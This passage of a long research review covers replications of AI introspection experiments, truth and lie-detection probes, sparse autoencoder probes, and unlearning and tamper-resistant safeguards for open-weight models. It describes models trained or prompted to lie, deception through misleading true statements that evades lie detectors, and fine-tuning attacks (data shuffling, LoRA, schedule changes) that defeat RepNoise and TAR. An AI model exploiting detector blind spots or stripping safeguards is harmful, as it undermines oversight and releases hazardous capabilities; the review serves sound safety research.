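Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. In Lindsey's protocol the injection continues during the answer, and steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to talk about bread whether or not it has noticed anything. This may explain some of the correct naming in the original experiment.

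Their controls also showed that Qwen sometimes went along with strange premises. At one of the better settings, its responses claimed in 29% of trials that it could feel that it had hands, and affirmed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of real injections were more frequent than either, so the detection rate is probably inflated but still reflects some real detection.

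Qwen reported injections into itself more often than injections into another model, which the researchers first took as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They later found that a prompt about Qwen itself lowered the rate just as much when it was about as long as the prompt about the other model, so prompt length had produced most of the gap.

### Finding nothing in Llama 3.1 405B

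Another researcher tried the protocol on Llama 3.1 405B, which had no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training methods.

Lederman and Mahowald had found the effect in the same model, and the choice of layer explains much of the contradiction. The researcher who found nothing injected concepts two thirds of the way through the model, as Lindsey had, and also tried three other layers between 70 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30 of 126, about a quarter of the way through. In their data, detection fell to 4.3% at layer 70, and correct naming fell to 0.7% at layer 80. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce about three successes on average, and none 6% of the time. The trials covered only two concepts,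 which makes a complete failure even more likely. Compressing the model to fit the available hardware may also have done some harm, but copying Lindsey's choice of layer was probably enough to miss most of the effect.

### Is it just a bias towards yes?

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the reports. Lindsey advised the project, so it is not an independent replication, but it used open models that others can check. In Gemma 3 27B, they found internal features that push the model towards answering "no" by default and become less active after an injection. Resetting these features to their normal levels cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Mostly different parts of the model handled naming the concept, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald.

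Macar and colleagues also tested whether the detected vectors simply point in a "yes" direction. If they did, reversing a vector should push the model towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

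A post covering 14 open models revived the objection in a different form. Its author compared how far injections moved the logits for the detection question and for unrelated factual questions. The average shift was only 0.01 larger for the detection question (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), although the difference ranged from −2.8 to +4.1 across individual models. Injections generally made models less certain, moving confident "no" answers towards "yes" and confident "yes" answers towards "no". The post also argued that counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey had, can hide this shift, because the odds of an extremely unlikely "yes" can increase severalfold while the model still answers "no".

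In Vogel's test, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" on unrelated questions from 0.001% to 0.005%, which multiplies the odds by about five. With the same explanatory passage in the prompt, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" on the detection question by about 150. A general shift toward "yes" therefore cannot explain most of that result, but it could explain the original rise from 0.15% to 0.52%, a factor of only 3.5.

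The reply to the post was that the injection was still on while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had removed it before asking the question, and their model could still pick some of the injected concepts from a list. This is a good answer to the claim that the model names a concept only because the injection is forcing it to produce the word, but a weaker answer to the worry about "yes", since an injection can leave traces after it ends. On confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 26 percentage points. The largest rise on questions about the injection was 39 points, but under several prompts the probability shifted more on the confusing questions.

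A model might also notice that something is odd without knowing that anyone has altered its activations. To test this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They first reproduced Lindsey's pattern in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. Both models then often classified the prompt-only trials as injections, and neither could reliably tell the two apart even when the prompt offered manipulation through text as a separate answer. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could be aware of its own state and still not know what caused it. Their result shows that Lindsey's two kinds of trial are not enough to distinguish awareness of an internal state from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

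### Which choices drive the disagreement

Most of the conflicting results differ in several choices at once. The comparisons below come closer to changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Model | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the explanatory passage | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Says yes after an injection | 0.3% | 39.9% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| Add the same passage | Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 75% | 38% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
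| Inject at layer 0 instead of 6 | OLMo 3 32B | Finds the altered sentence | 38% | 90% | Rubin and colleagues |
| Require the right concept as well as detection | Llama 3.1 405B | Success at layer 30 | 32% | 13% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Ask about anything unusual, without explaining the setup | Claude Opus 4.1 | Suggests awareness of the injection | about 20% | 4% | Lindsey |

The wording, the layer and the definition of success can each turn a clear result into a weak one, and they also interact. In Qwen3-235B, detection was best at layer 30 and correct naming at layer 70, so a team searching for the best layer will choose a different one depending on whether it counts detection or correct naming as success.

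Wording matters less in some models. Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Three prompts, including one that told the model to be conservative, gave moderate detection and no false alarms in both models. Two others, one of which gave no explanation, lowered detection and raised false alarms.

Singh and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in a third model, Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also got only 55% accuracy from that model when they described the injection without background text. With any of their five background texts, including one about gardening, accuracy was between 79% and 94%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a more sensitive measure than a written answer, so the wording may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

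### What a sceptic would have got right

Models report injected concepts more often than concepts nobody injected. Several teams have found this in open models, with false-alarm rates close to zero, and Macar and colleagues could weaken the effect by altering specific parts of a model. Heavily discounting the result because of its complex method would have misled a reader, since the gap between reporting rates of 20% and zero was too large to come from a search through settings. A better reason for caution was that outside researchers could not test Claude itself, and they still cannot.

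Lindsey's interpretation, that the models have limited, unreliable awareness of their own internal states, has held up less well. Lindsey conceded that the experiments did not directly show a model representing its own state. The evidence that models read the content of an injected thought is now weak for most of the models tested, though Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results with the list support the claim. The evidence that they detect an anomaly is good, but it fits explanations that involve no introspection. A reader who discounted the interpretation in 2025 would have been right, but the number of protocol choices had little to do with it. Even if Lindsey had fixed all eleven choices in advance, the experiment would still have had no trials in which something other than an injection made the model's state unusual. Finding this problem took experiments with more conditions and controls.

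The effect appears in models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, so it is not peculiar to Claude, but it seems to depend on training. Macar and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, reported an injected concept about as often when there was none as when there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection appeared only after a stage of training that used pairs of better and worse answers. Yet in Rubin and colleagues' test, the base version of the closely related OLMo 3 32B found the altered sentence 90% of the time, so whether a base model has the ability depends on which task counts as evidence of it.

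Small models have mostly failed when asked directly. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. Across 78,000 measurements, none of the models could report the changes better than chance. A probe reading the same activations detected the changes with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another, so the activations did contain the information. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported lower confidence after an intervention. The experiment differed from Lindsey's in more than model size, so it doesn't show that size alone explains the failures.

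In Neel Nanda's terms, models' detection of injected concepts turned out to be fiddly, and the claim that they can identify those concepts was closer to misleading. A reader who discounted results that depend on fragile choices would have been right to suspect that Lindsey's settings might not work on another model. But it would have been a mistake to treat their failure on Llama 3.1 405B as evidence that the effect was absent, because Lederman and Mahowald found it in that model at an earlier layer.

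## Probes for truth, deception and other concepts

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for reading a model's activations. Researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and record the activations a at one layer. They then fit a direction θ and a constant b so that

p = σ(θ · a + b)

comes out close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Unlike steering, a probe leaves the activations unchanged and only measures how far they lie along θ.

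A probe involves few protocol choices, mainly the layer, the position in the text and the examples. The labels are a weakness for safety work, because people can only label statements they know to be true or false. A probe could score perfectly on those statements by tracking what people generally believe, and would then fail on questions where the model represents the correct answer but most people believe a wrong one.

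### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps:

1. Answer each yes-or-no question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
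2. Record the model's activations at the end of each text.
3. Normalise the activations by subtracting the "Yes" average from every "Yes" text and the "No" average from every "No" text. This should remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between true and false.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, choosing θ and b to minimise a loss that uses no labels.

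If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ and the "No" text a probability p⁻, the loss for that question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second measures confidence. Without it, a probe could reach a perfect score by giving every text a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives the two texts about cats probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. The table compares this with three other pairs of probabilities.

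| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the probe in the last row gives the wrong answer on whether cats are mammals. The loss depends on whether the answers are coherent and not on whether they are correct, so somebody has to work out afterwards which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This inflates the accuracy only slightly. A probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%.

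They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had been trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers were "yes", gave 67.2% accuracy. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The most interesting test for safety put wrong answers at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS avoided the drop only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

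### How much the loss contributed

Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two normalised texts in each pair, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one point below CCS. Guessing would score 50%, so PCA kept 95% of CCS's gain over guessing. Nearly all of that gain therefore came from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, though many readers credited CCS's loss function.

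The closeness of the two results is less of a coincidence than it seems. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when scores are extreme, which resembles confidence, and the last term increases the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, so it already favours the properties that CCS's loss was designed to capture.

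Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, obtained higher accuracy with a modified loss, even though its probabilities clustered around 0.5, which the original loss's confidence term was supposed to prevent. A reader who had distrusted the original loss as needlessly complicated would have been right about that part of the method.

### Truth or whatever stands out

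In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that the loss cannot pick out knowledge at all. Let h be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the letter q. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

so a detector of the letter q scores as well as a perfect detector of truth. Their second theorem shows that any probe has a counterpart with the same loss that gives any set of answers one likes. To construct it, replace p with 1 − p for both texts in a pair wherever the answer needs to change. (This requires a corrected confidence term. Under the original one, changing 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7 would cut the loss from 0.10 to 0.05.)

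The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50% for every unsupervised method they tried. PCA and a clustering method had instead learned to tell which word had been added. CCS did the same with many random seeds but not with others, though the seed set only the probe's starting values.

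No dataset would contain such a pattern by accident, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural one, inserting the opinion of a character called Alice. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have tracked whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer rather than her opinion itself.

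In a third experiment, the prompt included worked examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, while PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate. These two simpler methods had failed more uniformly than CCS in the banana test, so the simpler methods were not consistently more robust.

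The theoretical disagreement is about how many features of a model behave like truth. Burns suggested there would be few enough to list, so researchers could pick out the one representing the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because a model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, adding more rules of logic to the loss would not be enough to identify the model's own knowledge.

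### Probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b. Their supervised probes, trained on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy dropped to between 37% and 41%. It reached only 53 to 60% after they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data. They kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, which should have raised the measured accuracy.

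Their CCS probes achieved very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracies of only 50 to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probes gave plain sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04. The probes had apparently learned to detect the negation, which normalisation was supposed to remove.

Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment was not a close replication of Burns and colleagues'. Its contrast pairs were short sentences and their negations, whereas the original pairs mostly came from longer, structured prompts. It used LLaMA, which generates text from left to right, and the one model of that type in the original study scored only about 62%. The type of probe may also have mattered. Subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average position along every straight direction, so a linear probe could hardly have separated them this cleanly.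 Levinstein and Herrmann reported figures from a small neural network with 100 hidden units, which can use differences that a linear probe misses. However, they got similar results with other settings, so the network may not fully explain the separation.

They also make a theoretical argument that applies whatever settings are used. For any statement x and property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals 1. A detector of statements that are "true and commonly believed" is therefore perfectly coherent. Supervised probes have a related problem, because people will mostly label statements that are both true and commonly believed.

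The protocol choices that clearly changed results were the seed, the prompt and the part of the model the probe read. Instructions to interpret questions literally improved accuracy on a set of common misconceptions for Chinchilla, but not consistently for other models. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* identifies another choice. The original study used equal numbers of questions with each answer in every training set, without much comment. An unequal mix can make the method fail, and balancing the answers requires knowing them, which somewhat undermines the claim that the method works without labels.

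*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) treats the problem as one of normalisation. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, which is between the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Better normalisation could remove other distractions, but only if researchers know what they are.

### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

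Burns and colleagues did not test their probe on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test. Such a test requires cases where a model says something while believing the opposite, and it is hard to verify what a model believes. A model trained to give false answers might have come to believe them, or it might produce them by reflex.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) addressed this by training 13 models to lie and checking their written reasoning for the hidden belief. Cooney also collected prompted lies, where the prompt gives the model a motive to lie, from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The four detectors were another model that read the reasoning, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's words, and two activation probes.

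All four detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. The two probes and the word-probability classifier did much worse on the models trained to lie. The detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

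The drop fits the pattern that Farquhar and colleagues found, although they studied unsupervised probes. When a model is prompted to lie, a probe could learn to detect the prompt's encouragement rather than the lie itself. Training a model to lie removes that cue. Whether or not this explains the drop, the choice of test data changed the conclusion about every detector that did not read the model's reasoning.

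A lie detector can also miss deception that involves no false statement. For example, someone who ate the last biscuit can mislead by saying truthfully that the dog was in the kitchen. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss these. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to earlier truth probes on other grounds. They identify three flawed assumptions behind those probes and propose one that sorts statements into more than two classes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception.

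Newer studies at least plan for the problem. The lie-detection experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of four models, then scores it on kinds of lie that were not in its training data. It counts an answer as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer where it otherwise gives a right one. But Llama has held-out data for all three extra kinds of lie, Mistral and Qwen for two, and Gemma for one, so a probe could seem to generalise better on one model just because the kinds of lie it was tested on were easier to detect.

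### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

For concepts that are easier to label than lying, we can compare a complicated tool directly with a simple one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its encoder turns the activations a into a list f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation â. In its original form, training minimises

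|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where no fᵢ can be negative and λ sets how strongly to penalise non-zero entries. Each entry is called a feature, and the hope is that each will stand for one concept a person can understand, such as "living rooms".

To use an autoencoder as a probe, researchers pick the k features that differ most between positive and negative examples and fit an ordinary classifier to only those features. This adds choices about the autoencoder's size, sparsity, design, training data and seed, as well as k. The argument for this method is that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

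Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main results with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a practitioner who could choose among five ordinary methods with one who could also use autoencoder probes. For each dataset, each practitioner picked the method that did best on validation data, and the researchers then scored that method on the test data, which avoided the selection effect of choosing methods by their test scores.

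With plenty of data, adding the autoencoders slightly lowered the average score. They gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected them to help in these conditions. They also did worse on test data that differed from the training data. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French.

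An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain its dataset, but they showed how a weak comparison could create such an advantage. The earlier study took each autoencoder feature's highest value at any position in the text. It did the same with ordinary activations, for which this method works poorly. The table shows how often autoencoder probes won under different comparisons.

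| Autoencoder probe | Ordinary probes | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last position | Read the last position | 2.2% |
| Pools the whole text | Read the last position | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last position and a learned weighting of the whole text | 8.7% |

The improved baseline eliminated more than half of the apparent wins, but the counts are probably small. The three percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports a sample size of 60. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reports that its conclusions had become substantially more negative since an earlier post.

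Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model, then tested them on new datasets and unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. Probes using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 features fitted it well, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The two projects are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

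The autoencoders probably did worse mainly because they discarded information that was useful for the probe, rather than because of the extra protocol choices. An ordinary probe trained on â, the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the activations themselves. No choice of features could restore the lost information. Adding a step to a method can therefore worsen its results even when the step is done correctly.

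The linear probe's score also shows that a method with few design choices can work well outside its training data. However, harmful requests are easier to recognise than lies, because the harm is usually visible in the text.

### The case for discovery

Defenders of autoencoders argue that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. A linear probe uses labels to find the best direction for the concept, while an autoencoder has to divide up the activations without any information about which concepts people will look for. In the title of a 2025 paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using autoencoders "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

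In Smith and colleagues' own project, for example, an autoencoder feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. This led the team to notice that only the harmless examples included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder, but its near-perfect score was partly due to the autoencoder's role in cleaning the data.

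Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar flaws. In a dataset for telling AI writing from human writing, a feature for punctuation did well because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature exposed grammatical errors in sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled correct. They could also find both problems with ordinary probes. For the first, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text and looked at where it responded most. This weakens the claim that finding such flaws requires an autoencoder, though a researcher without one might not have thought to look.

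Sam Marks, replying to the DeepMind results, thought they showed a limit of interpretability in general more than of autoencoders. He saw no strong reason to expect that relying on a few concepts would help, so even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better. A fairer test, raised in the same discussion, would let people use the features' meanings to exclude irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three datasets, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. Removing the low-ranked features raised the score on two datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were small compared with the original drop on unfamiliar data.

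Some results favour autoencoders. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that a modified autoencoder probe beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, though Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the ordinary probes used only one position in the text. Smith and colleagues think autoencoders show promise for auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about text datasets. They also praise Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design that reduces some known faults in the features. Their team made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool.

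### Different seeds, different features

If autoencoders are used to discover features, it matters whether a second researcher would find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set their starting values. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

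For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. For one with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. The matching method made little difference, since taking each feature's nearest neighbour gave almost the same result.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Some features evidently recur reliably, while others depend almost entirely on the seed. Some of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active.

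Larger autoencoders shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design, trained with the penalty in the formula above, was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps only the k largest entries. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of the older design had found that more than 90% of features were shared, which gave little reason to expect 30% in a larger autoencoder of a newer design.

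A fixed seed can also hide the problem. Google DeepMind initialised every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. Another team used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the team's good results depended on the shared seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

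How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. A feature that reveals a flaw in a dataset is useful even if it appears in only one run out of nine, because anyone can check the dataset. But some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and confirm that none would lead it to lie. Finding no deception feature in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has none, since another seed might have produced one.

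## Unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can retrain the model can usually undo this. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers cannot screen the inputs and outputs of a downloaded copy or recall a release. Machine unlearning is intended to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive fine-tuning, which is further training on data chosen by whoever holds the model.

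Claims that unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards work are unusually easy to refute, because a safeguard has to hold under every choice open to an attacker, and one setting that breaks it disproves the claim. By contrast, a researcher can show that steering can work by finding one set of protocol choices under which it does.

### Representation misdirection for unlearning

Researchers usually score unlearning with two tests, one of what the model should forget and one of what it should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a widely used test of forgetting made up of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. Each question has four options,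 so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. To test what the model kept, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

They also introduced a method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It needs a forget set, such as biology papers on hazardous topics, and a retain set of harmless text, for which they used Wikipedia articles. Before training, the researcher draws a random direction u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The model then trains to minimise

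L = |a′(x_f) − c·u|² + α |a′(x_r) − a(x_r)|²

where x_f is text from the forget set, x_r is text from the retain set, and a and a′ are the activations at one chosen layer in the original and the retrained model. The first term, the forget loss, pushes the activations for hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. The second, the retain loss, holds the activations for harmless text where they were. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this makes the model less confident about its next word, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

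The researcher has to choose the layer, the target length c, the weight α, the number of training steps and the two datasets. Li and colleagues searched over layers and numbers of steps and tuned α for each model. The table shows some of the settings they chose, with percentage scores before and after unlearning.

| Model | Layer | c | α | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
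| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The best c was 46 times larger for two of the models than for the third, so someone applying RMU to a new model could not safely copy the settings from an old one. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, a later variant that sets the target's length as a multiple of the original activations' length. This removes some guesswork, but the researcher still has to choose the multiple. Searching for good settings cannot explain the drops, which exceed 30 points on more than a thousand biology questions.

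The MMLU averages don't show some of the damage to neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 65% to 45% on computer security, though both subjects include plenty of harmless material.

RMU replaced CUT, a more elaborate method by the same team. CUT took the difference between a model's activations when told it was a novice at some hazardous topic and when told it was an expert, then pushed the activations in the novice direction. Li and colleagues later found that the direction contributed nothing to the unlearning. CUT worked because it made the activations very large, and random directions did just as well. The original explanation was wrong, but the results held up after the team removed the unnecessary part. The direction does matter for side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a vector associated with truthfulness as RMU's target, and the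 model became more truthful on a separate test while still unlearning.

### What a low score leaves open

Li and colleagues tried to recover the unlearned knowledge. Linear probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50. They ran this test on only two questions. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set did restore the knowledge. They acknowledged this and said that their method was meant for closed models, whose developers can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning.

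The benchmark also has weaknesses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. A low score is ambiguous too, since a model may know the answer but fail to produce the right letter. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker and colleagues, 2024) argues that many unlearning benchmarks share properties that can make a method look like an advance when it isn't one, although it adds that a fully comprehensive benchmark would be extremely hard to build.

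### Two defences retested

In 2024 two teams claimed to have built safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues' RepNoise pushes a model's activations for harmful questions towards random noise at every layer. They reported that a Llama 2 model treated this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR). TAR first scrambles the activations for hazardous text, much as RMU does, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. In the first version of the paper, the team claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, after tests with 28 attacks.

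In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both. They used the two teams' released models and mostly used the kinds of attack that the teams said those models could resist. For TAR, the percentages are scores on WMDP's biology questions.

| What changed | Defence | Original evaluation | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the fine-tuning data, five runs | RepNoise | Resists | Worst run about as harmful as the undefended model at two learning rates |
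| Order of the fine-tuning data, five runs | TAR | About 25% for two attacks, 45% for a third | Highest score above 60% for all three |
| Fine-tuning software | RepNoise | Resists | As vulnerable as the undefended model |
| Learning-rate schedule | TAR | Attack sometimes fails | Attack succeeds consistently |
| Prompt format and method of reading answers | TAR, first release | About 25% | Above 45% |

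The RepNoise code disabled shuffling of the fine-tuning data, so every run of a given attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers with shuffling off, but the result was not robust.

The highest score from five runs is the right statistic here, although reporting it would normally introduce a selection effect, because an attacker can also run the attack five times and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent runs will succeed 67% of the time. Averages mislead for the same reason. Only two of the 28 attacks on TAR used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and both largely broke the defence. These two attacks barely affect an average over all 28, but a real attacker would choose LoRA.

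The prompt-format result is the least secure because Qi and colleagues changed the prompt format and the method of reading answers at the same time, and a score just above 45% is close to what picking the longest answer would achieve. They took the score as evidence that the model had kept its knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a fault in the training data that supports this interpretation.

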